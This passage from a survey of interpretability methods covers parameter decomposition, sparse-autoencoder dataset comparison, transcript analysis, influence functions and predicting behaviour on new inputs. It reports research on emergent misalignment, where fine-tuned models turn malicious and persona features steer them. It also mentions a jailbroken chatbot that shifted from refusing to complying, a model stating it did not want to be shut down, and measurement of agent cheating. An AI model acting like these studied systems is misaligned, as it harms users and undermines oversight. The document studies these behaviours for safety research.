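Removing unlisted parts one at a time misses the redundant pair, and removing them all at once misses the cancelling pair. VPD's rule avoids both mistakes because it covers removing "any combination" of the unlisted parts.

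Even that rule doesn't determine whether to list A or B. An explanation could list A on one prompt and B on the next, although the model did the same thing on both. This would lower the frequency loss, because it spreads the importance over two parts. Someone comparing the two lists might wrongly conclude that the model used a different mechanism on each prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately bad decomposition to show why we need a strict rule. For every training example *x*, we invent a part that produces the model's output on *x* and list it as important only on *x*. We then add one more part so that the total equals the original weights. Each training example's explanation is now a single part, which reproduces the output perfectly when we remove all the others. But the parts are a lookup table of the training data, and we could make them without looking inside the model.

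For example, we could split a model that multiplies its input by 3 into three parts: one with weight 3 for the input 1, another with weight 3 for the input 2, and a leftover part with weight −3, which keeps the total at 3. Each explanation is right for its own input. But if we combine them, the weight is 6, so the model would answer 6 instead of 3 for the first input and 12 instead of 6 for the second. VPD's rule rejects this decomposition. The second part is unlisted for the input 1, so switching it on shouldn't change the answer, but doing so doubles it.

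The same reasoning gives a condition for single-example explanations to add up. Let *S*₁ be the list of important parts for *x*₁, let *S*₂ be the list for *x*₂, and let *f*(*x* | *S*) be the model's output on *x* using only the parts in *S*. Then we want

*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁) and *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₂).

The extra parts from *S*₂ are unlisted on *x*₁, so VPD's rule covers switching them on. If the rule holds, researchers could merge the lists for a few prompts into an account of, for example, how the model closes brackets, and then merge such accounts into broader ones. The all-at-once rule doesn't guarantee that merging works, because it doesn't cover running the model with some of the unlisted parts switched on.

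### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average token position needed 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%.

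Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about a fifth on a typical prediction. The original model had reached about the same loss after 12% of its training. Keeping every subcomponent and dropping only Δ gave a loss of 2.72, so nearly all of the increase came from removing subcomponents that VPD had labelled unimportant, which may each have very little effect but have a noticeable effect together.

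The team also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, under three ways of counting the units. The comparison was somewhat unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match each layer's activations.

When the transcoders also trained on the final output, some of them did better than VPD under the conditions they had trained for, but much worse under others. One raised the loss by about 0.23 under its training conditions, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Transcoders that had trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer received inputs containing errors from the replacements before it. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition, which is some evidence that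 its subcomponents are closer to what the model computes.

VPD also doesn't seem to split its parts into ever narrower ones when more are available. About 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, whether VPD had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with the number available. Because VPD doesn't seem to split its parts this way, a shared step should be easier to recognise across prompts than it was with the "during" features.

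However, VPD produces different parts when it is repeated from different random starting values. The write direction of a subcomponent had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with its best match in another run, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful decompositions of the same model. If so, two researchers could combine their explanations only if they had used the same decomposition.

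### How robust the decomposition is

The team tested how far the "any combination" rule holds by using an optimiser to search for damaging masks and measuring the divergence from the original model. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damage the output, so the condition for merging explanations is not guaranteed to hold.

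Perfect robustness would be the wrong goal, though, because superposition makes even subcomponents that the model isn't really using add a little noise, much as interference weights do. Suppose 10,000 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some score at random. Together they typically change it by about 1, since 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If an adversary removes all the negative ones, the rest change it by about 50. To limit this, the researchers made the adversary in these tests use the same values of *r* for every input in a batch, so it had to find flaws common to many inputs.

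They don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest aiming for robustness to the combinations people are likely to use. For merging explanations, these combinations would be unions of the lists for real prompts, which one could test directly. Such unions are much less adversarial than masks chosen by 320 steps of optimisation, so explanations might merge better than one would expect from these figures.

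The choice of test strongly affects the explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, and built an attribution graph from the result. Without random or adversarial masks, they needed only six subcomponents, which form two neat pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other identifies "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow.

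With everything else removed, those six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original. This is a warning sign because it means they leave out whatever supports other words. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks returned 150 subcomponents, which give "her" a probability of 0.443 under such masks.

The same search on "The prince lost", where the answer is "his", gave 160 subcomponents. Of these, 95 also appeared at the same position in the princess graph, a Jaccard index of 0.44. The shared subcomponents include the pathway that detects the verb but not the one that carries the female attribute.

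Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many published circuits share the weakness of the six-part graph, because researchers tested them by removing everything else in one fixed way. The two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the same task may be an example. But 150 parts may be too many. With only one prompt, the adversary isn't limited to flaws common to many inputs, so some of those parts may be needed only to stop it from exploiting noise.

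### Attention spread over several heads

VPD can also help explain why the model attends where it does. Like Franco and colleagues' method, it splits a head's attention score into pieces that read one direction at each of two positions. Each piece pairs a subcomponent of the "query" matrix, which reads the current position *d*, with a subcomponent of the "key" matrix, which reads an earlier position *s*, and contributes

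(*v*_q · *x*_d) × *F* × (*v*_k · *x*_s),

where *v*_q and *v*_k are the directions that the two subcomponents read, and *x*_d and *x*_s are the activations at the two positions. *F* depends only on the weights of the head and the distance between the positions, so it plays the part of a virtual weight.

In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens and have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing other query subcomponents had hardly any visible effect on average attention. Someone studying one head at a time would probably have credited only the head where this behaviour is strongest.

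Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It pairs with one key subcomponent for "it" and another for words such as "there", which helps the model recognise phrases like "it is" and "there are". The detector is crude and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent has the same role throughout the dataset, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but weakly or not at all on other colons. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

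They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The team had picked emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so this is a favourable case. Still, they worked out the edit from the subcomponent's role, without training on any examples of the new behaviour. That is better evidence for the role than a label that only fits the subcomponent's top examples.

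### Limits and later work

The full set of subcomponents is not yet a global explanation, because it doesn't show how the subcomponents interact. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to estimate the connections in their attribution graphs. The nodes in these graphs are the same across prompts, but the estimated connections hold only for one prompt. Their paper includes some early work on interactions that hold more generally.

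The parts also depend on a dataset. The parts and Δ add up to the model's weights for any input, but VPD learned from the Pile which subcomponents are needed for a given input. The claim that only a few are enough is therefore about text like the Pile, and it may fail on very different text.

Another problem is how to group the subcomponents. Each belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism can span several. The team's method looks for the grouping with the lowest total cost, where each group costs

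*s* × (log₂ *k* + *α* × *n*).

Here *s* is the number of token positions at which any member of the group is important, *k* is the number of groups, and *n* is the number of subcomponents in the group. Merging groups reduces *k*, but a large group adds a lot to the quantity being minimized if its members are often important separately. The method therefore tends to merge subcomponents that are important at the same positions.

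The result depends on *α*, which the team did not tune carefully. The method also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same token position, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different positions. The team rarely used the groups in their analyses because most subcomponents made sense individually.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of deciding which subcomponents belong together. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared importance scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A measure based on the subcomponents' effects on the output, which Mayner had predicted would do better, scored −0.01.

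Nobody knows the right grouping for the 67-million-parameter model, so Mayner tested how well the most important groups preserved its predictions. Grouping by shared importance again did better than the alternatives, which supports the current approach but doesn't show that the groups are the model's real mechanisms. Shared importance scored about 0 on 27 artificial decompositions where it carried no useful information, while the measure based on output effects scored 0.36.

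The most serious criticism is about scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls the four-layer model a toy and reports that in larger models VPD's parts are uninterpretable and poor for editing. VPD has several sensitive settings that rivals may not tune well, but the VPD paper contains no results for a larger language model that could answer the criticism. Goodfire's own *Paper Summary* says the technique will probably need further changes before it works at larger scales.

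## Starting from patterns in a dataset

The methods described so far start inside the model, from the explanation of a single output or from the weights. Researchers can also start by finding a pattern across many outputs, then pick out examples and look for the mechanism behind them. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, published in 2023, describes this as working "top-down" and predicts that it will eventually meet the bottom-up approach in the middle. If the outputs are a random sample, the pattern already describes the distribution they came from, so the difficult part is finding the mechanism.

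### Comparing two sets of documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder to find out how sets of documents differ, such as the answers of two chat models to the same prompts. Their method has five steps:

1. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features turns its activations into feature activations for every token.
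2. For each feature, they keep only the highest activation anywhere in the document. The resulting list of numbers is the document's "SAE embedding".
3. They calculate the share of documents in each set that activate the feature at all, and subtract one share from the other.
4. They take up to 200 features with the largest differences. A language model relabels each one using ten texts that activate it and ten that don't, then merges the labels into at most ten descriptions.
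5. A language model acting as a judge reads every document and decides whether each description fits it.

Suppose models A and B each answer four prompts, and the table gives the highest activation of three features in each answer.

| Answer | Asks for more detail | Uses a table | Mentions food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompt 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A, prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, prompt 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
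| A, prompt 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, prompt 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, prompt 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, prompt 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B, prompt 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first feature is active in 75% of A's answers and 25% of B's, a difference of 50 percentage points. The difference is −50 points for tables and zero for food. Both models mention food when the prompt is about food. The judge then reads the answers and finds that A's second answer contained only a rhetorical question. A therefore asks for more detail in two answers and B in one, so the verified difference is 25 points.

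Taking the maximum means a property counts even if it appears only once in a long document. It also gives long documents more chances to activate each feature. If a feature has a 0.1% chance of activating on each token, it will be active in about 10% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. Two models that differ only in how much they write could therefore seem to differ in many other ways.

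### How well the comparison works

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on datasets where they knew the true difference, either the tone of a chat response or the genre of a film. A language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the top five features matched that difference. The features averaged 0.80 for tone and 0.75 for genre. When the team instead gave both sets to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.78 for tone and 0.90 for genre.

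The method did better when nobody knew the answer in advance. The team compared it with two procedures in which a language model lists the differences between answers to each prompt and then summarises or clusters them. The differences described using features were larger on average when verified. For example, Grok-4 asked for more context or detail more often than nine other leading models of the time, 46 points ahead of the next highest. Because the feature method could reuse each answer's embedding, comparing three models with the others took 3.5 million tokens, compared with at least 25 million for the language-model procedures. In comparisons of only two sets of answers, the features captured the distinctive qualities about as well as the other procedures, or slightly worse.

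The other alternative is a dense embedding, a list of numbers that together represent a text's meaning but can't be interpreted individually. Dense embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as time or money. When Jiang and colleagues used only the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how people had written the solutions, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These groups were less distinct. When a language model reassigned the solutions using only the group descriptions, it put 55% to 75% back in their original group, compared with 94% and 98% for two of the dense groups and 42% for the third.

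SAE embeddings also matched or beat dense ones at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a dense embedding found a text about loops, while the SAE embedding found a text that kept repeating itself. The size of such advantages depends on the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that in some classification tests the advantage of pooled SAE features shrinks when researchers add a dense baseline with a better way of pooling tokens.

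Jiang and colleagues also looked for features that became steadily more common over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more nuanced answers that mentioned trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models began to offer follow-ups tailored to the conversation. Some of these trends would appear by chance, since five random frequencies are in rising order one time in 120 and there are tens of thousands of features. The judge's check helps with bad labels, but it doesn't rule out chance trends because it uses the same answers. A third finding is better supported because the team tested it on 185 new prompts. Newer models increasingly treated objects as people when asked to play a character, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

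Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, made this kind of test routine. They used 1,000 real user prompts to find differences between two models and another 500 to check them. They also replaced the single frequency difference with two scores:

- **Frequency** is the share of answer pairs in which the description applies to one model more than the other.
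- **Accuracy** is the share of those pairs in which it applies more to the model it names.

A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right gives the same 10-point difference as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

On these scores, an improved language-model procedure did about as well as an adapted version of the SAE method. The language-model procedure also gave more abstract descriptions. For example, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The language-model procedure described this as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. In another test, one model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496, but only the language-model procedure reported the difference in length.

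Kempf and colleagues also tried both methods on a model trained in an earlier study to assume that the user was female. Neither method found this assumption, because both start from the model's outputs and the assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts.

### Whose features they are

The features in an SAE embedding belong to the reader model. When Llama reads an answer by GPT-5, Llama's features describe the text, and the same ones would activate if a person had written it. Finding that GPT-5's answers often activate a feature for trade-offs therefore doesn't show which features GPT-5 has, or why it mentions trade-offs. Researchers also can't test the finding by ablating the feature, because changing Llama has no effect on GPT-5.

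This changes if the reader is the model that wrote the answer and it reads the answer together with the original prompt. Its activations are then the ones it had while writing, so a feature that differs between two sets of answers could be part of the cause of their difference or just a by-product. Finding out which requires an intervention.

### From tokens to conversational turns

Comparing datasets requires one description per document, but ordinary sparse autoencoders describe each token separately. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Keeping only each feature's maximum activation across the document shortens the list but doesn't change what the features represent.

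Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead changed what the autoencoder learns from. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation,

*x̄* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*,

and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct *x̄*. Averaging favours whatever the tokens share. In a turn of 100 tokens, a direction with a value of 1 at every token keeps its value of 1, while a direction with a value of 10 at a single token falls to 0.1. The cost is that a single decisive word can disappear.

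They trained these autoencoders on conversations with chatbots, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the model. In one test turn, the chatbot gave 95 as the largest number under 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. The ordinary features concerned digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

That label could be misleading, as labels from top examples often are. If chatbots in the dataset usually got these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle itself would have the same top examples as a feature for wrong answers. Checking whether the feature still fires on "88" would help to distinguish the two.

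Der and colleagues also compared the features on 2,000 turns. A language model matched a list of feature labels to the right turn out of ten 95% of the time when the list came from the maximum activations of ordinary features, and 74% of the time when it came from turn-averaged features. But when the model judged which list described the turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged one 80% of the time. Turn-averaged features are therefore worse for recognising a particular text but better for describing what kind of text it is.

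*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by training some features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. Der and colleagues argue that this would miss features that matter throughout a turn but activate only at scattered points.

A turn-averaged feature describes only one turn, so the explanation is still local, but averaging makes attribution graphs of long conversations much smaller. With four layers and 128 features at each position, the graph of a 250-token conversation with ten turns has 128,000 possible nodes if features are kept separate for each token, and 5,120 if they are averaged over each turn. In one 14-turn conversation, a model first refused requests, then complied, and finally repeated itself. Der and colleagues traced the repetition to a feature for jailbreak attempts, and traced that feature to others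 for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

This conversation was hand-picked, and the broader tests were less favourable. Across 300 conversations, edges between turn-averaged features predicted the effects of interventions less well than edges between ordinary features, and the predictions got worse as conversations grew longer. In another test, each question related to one paragraph of a long system prompt. That paragraph's share of the attribution always rose, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and ordinary features did about as well.

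A "nested" autoencoder may link turns and tokens better. Half of its features learn to reconstruct the average of the turn, and all of them together learn to reconstruct each token. Its graphs had the highest completeness and replacement scores of the three types of autoencoder.

### Searching agent transcripts

An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can fail for reasons that are visible only in a whole transcript. Docent, a tool from the AI research lab Transluce, uses language models to read large collections of transcripts. In the workflow described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model reads each transcript separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A later step groups the answers by root cause. Transluce no longer recommends an earlier version of this process, described in its *Search and clustering*.

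The method resembles the aggregation of single-example explanations, except that each explanation is a language model's reading of the text. It gives researchers specific cases to study, not just a frequency. Transluce used one version to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents. As Transluce describes it, the tool compares a failed run by one model with the other's successful runs on the same task, then assesses whether avoiding the mistake made in the failed run mattered to the success. This is better than counting mistakes, since successful runs may contain them too. But nobody reruns the agent without the mistake, so the result remains an interpretation of the transcripts.

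Docent also helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a judge can apply, in order to measure how common the behaviour is. For rare behaviours, the result depends heavily on the judge's false positives. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the judge catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 288 transcripts, nearly three times the true number, and fewer than a third of them will be real cases.

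### Tracing an output to the training data

A pattern in the training data can also explain a pattern in outputs. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chat model, and found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. Many of the responses to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 also used the phrase on new prompts, while a related model trained on other data never did. Tulu-3 was especially likely to use it when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes used it even on coding problems.

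The team found this link by noticing a strange phrase. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, are a systematic way to look for such links. They estimate how the model's output would differ if the training data had contained one more copy of a given example.

Retraining the model for every example would cost far too much, so researchers use an approximation. Let *f* be a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of a response, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss on training example *z*. Then

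influence of *z* = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. For example, a model might have a single parameter, and raising it might increase *f* at a rate of 3 and reduce the loss on *z* at a rate of 2. If the curvature were 4, the influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Adding one extra copy of *z* to a dataset of a million examples would then raise *f* by about 1.5 millionths.

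Influence functions depend on a model's Hessian, which is enormous for a language model, and until 2023 researchers had used them only on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Anthropic extended them to models with up to 52 billion. When an 810-million-parameter model said it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with its response but were otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts were about survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence, but no single text had enough influence to suggest that the model was reciting it.

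These results link an output to training texts but don't explain what the model learned from them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the output in the formula with a measure of one internal part of the model, and uses only that part's parameters. It studies induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "B" more likely after another "A".

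The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. To test their influence, the researchers retrained small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples (at most 10% of the data) delayed the development of induction heads, and repeating these examples made the heads develop sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had no such effect.

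This is causal evidence connecting a pattern in a dataset to a known mechanism. However, the influential examples mainly changed how soon the heads appeared, and the heads eventually became about equally strong either way. The heads began to develop even when the model learned from only 5% of the examples in the period studied. Chen and colleagues also found that the models' ability to use earlier context rose and fell with the strength of the heads. They present this as causal evidence that the heads produce the ability, but repetitive text might improve both separately, and they acknowledge that a hidden factor could be involved.

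Most behaviours don't have such a well-understood mechanism. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method for these cases. It fits a simple, readable model that predicts a behaviour from sparse features, then estimates how individual training pairs changed that model. The attribution is only as good as the simple model's approximation of the behaviour.

### From a behaviour to its features and possible origins

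To link a pattern in a model's outputs to a mechanism, researchers need features from that model and interventions showing that these features contribute to the pattern. Two studies of emergent misalignment come closest to making this link. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects.

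In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the average activation of 2.1 million sparse features before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts likely to bring out the behaviour. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations. The ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly included one for a "toxic persona". This method resembles the comparison between document sets, but here the features belong to the model that misbehaves.

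In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this with four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, then looked for where the features came from. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another copy on good advice about the same subject. They measured misalignment by sampling 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and those trained on good advice at most 0.4% of the time.

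For each feature *i*, they calculated

Δᵢ = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the aligned model

over the same 44 prompts. Comparing two fine-tuned models cancels changes that come from the subject matter alone. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases still had nothing obvious to do with alignment. The team therefore read the labels and picked features for things like jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, along with some for refusal and safety that had become less active. This gave 25 to 39 candidates per model.

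Steering with about 20% of the candidates made aligned models misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Random features from the same 200 almost never had this effect, so the labels were useful. The size of Δ did not predict how well steering would work, which suggests that a feature can change a lot along with a behaviour without having much effect on it.

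Steering an aligned model shows that a feature can produce misalignment, but not that it does so in the fine-tuned model. Suppressing the feature in the fine-tuned model is a more informative test. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1% for all three subjects, and strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also worked well. But the features that best produced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it when suppressed, so they are probably not the main cause in those models. The team also chose the best steering strength for each feature, so these results are something of a best case.

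Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases.

The team turned web documents into pairs of prompts and responses, keeping the human-written content. Training on these pairs did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini wrote new pairs based on the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with much less incoherence. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%. The documents' content therefore contributes to the effect, but so does either the question-and-answer style or something about model-written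 text, and the experiment doesn't separate these two.

The origin of the features is also uncertain. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the million documents are a substitute. A document that activates a feature may not be one the model learned it from. Testing that would require adding or removing such documents during the original training. Chen and colleagues did this for much smaller models, but Vetter and colleagues could not afford to.

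Steering doesn't show which earlier features activate a persona feature on a particular question, or how that feature leads to one harmful answer rather than another. Attribution graphs for some of the misaligned answers could help to show this. Comparing the graphs across questions would show whether the answers share a mechanism or only a persona feature.

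## Predicting behaviour on inputs not yet seen

An explanation of how a model works, and not only of what it did on a few examples, should help us predict the model's behaviour on inputs not used to build the explanation. Such predictions directly test whether an explanation of some examples extends to a distribution, and the test applies to every method described so far.

An explanation has to predict a model's behaviour better than the obvious guess does. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model gets 98.6% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, so anyone can predict its answers with 98.6% accuracy just by adding the numbers. An explanation would be much more impressive if it predicted which 140 or so of the 10,000 sums the model gets wrong, and what it answers instead.

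### Interventions and new inputs

Most predictions that interpretability researchers make are about interventions. When researchers reversed the "ends in 6" features on 36+59, they were testing what would happen if part of the model changed while the input stayed the same. Predicting the model's answer to a new sum is a different task, because the input changes instead of the model. An explanation might predict the result of every intervention on the prompts it came from and still fail on new prompts, where the model may rely on other parts.

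In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs, as well as how well they explain its behaviour on familiar ones. To show that such prediction is possible, they trained hundreds of small transformers that behaved alike on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones, then tried to predict the differences from the models' internals.

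### Attention patterns that predict a rule

In the main experiment, a transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and labels it true or false. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. The model could learn either of two rules:

- **Equal count:** the string is true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Nested:** the string is true if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and, in addition, *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*.

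The string "(()())" satisfies both rules, since it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and is properly nested. The string "())(" has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly with either rule. A separate set of 1,000 strings like "())(" showed which rule each model had learned.

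The team trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data and the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, most followed one rule or the other fairly consistently.

A few one-layer models instead labelled a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would be right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on data like their training data. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on ordinary inputs can determine what a model does on unusual ones, and even many explanations of ordinary inputs would probably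 not reveal it.

To predict the rule, the researchers looked at where each attention head attends from the end of the string, which is where the model gives its answer. They called a position a violation if more parentheses had closed than opened by then. A head counted as "hierarchical" if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. There were two main types:

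- A violation-detecting head attends more to violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last position is one, and to the other positions if it isn't.

The only violation in "())(" is at the third symbol. A violation-detecting head would attend mostly to that symbol, and a sign-matching head would attend to the other three.

Models in which at least one head was hierarchical on familiar strings usually followed the nested rule on unfamiliar ones. This was also true among two-layer models and among three-layer models. Attention patterns improved predictions even when the researchers knew a model's depth and training settings. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nested rule.

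A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "My dog that can swim does bark", where only the second gives the correct question, "Does my dog that can swim bark?". Models with an attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary in sentences like those in training were much more likely to get the unfamiliar kind right.

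### When a predictive pattern works against the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the nested behaviour. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any pattern. In models with violation-detecting heads, this made the labels for unfamiliar strings less consistent with the nested rule, as one would expect if the heads help to apply it. In models with sign-matching heads, it made the labels *more* consistent, so these heads interfere with the nested rule even though their presence predicts that a model follows it. In the language models, removing the predictive pattern had almost no effect.

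Similarly, fever is a good sign of infection even though it helps the body fight it. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nested rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Researchers who discarded every pattern that failed an ablation test would lose some good predictors, which complicates the case for requiring causal evidence. But strengthening the sign-matching heads to make a model follow the nested rule more reliably would probably have the opposite effect. Decisions about how to change a model therefore still need causal evidence.

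The prediction also depended on having many models, because nobody could have learned from a single model that hierarchical heads tend to accompany the nested rule. The result generalises from some trained models to others made in the same way, but there are no 270 comparable versions of a leading language model to study. With only one model, causal evidence may be a better guide. Li and colleagues cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one.

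Ablation results can also fail to hold on new inputs. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. An ablation that has no effect on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part doesn't matter.

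### Proofs that use an explanation

Predictions can fail on inputs that nobody has tried. A proof can cover those too, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how an explanation can make one shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For each model *M*, they wanted a number *b* such that

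E[accuracy of *M*] ≥ *b*,

where the average is over all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy but take about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A compact proof replaces this with a calculation *C* on the model's weights that takes fewer operations, plus a mathematical argument that *C*(*M*′) is never higher than the true accuracy for *any* model *M*′ of this type. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guaranteed accuracy much lower than the true accuracy, but never higher.

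The models have one attention head and no MLP layers. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so most of its attention goes to the largest number, and it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

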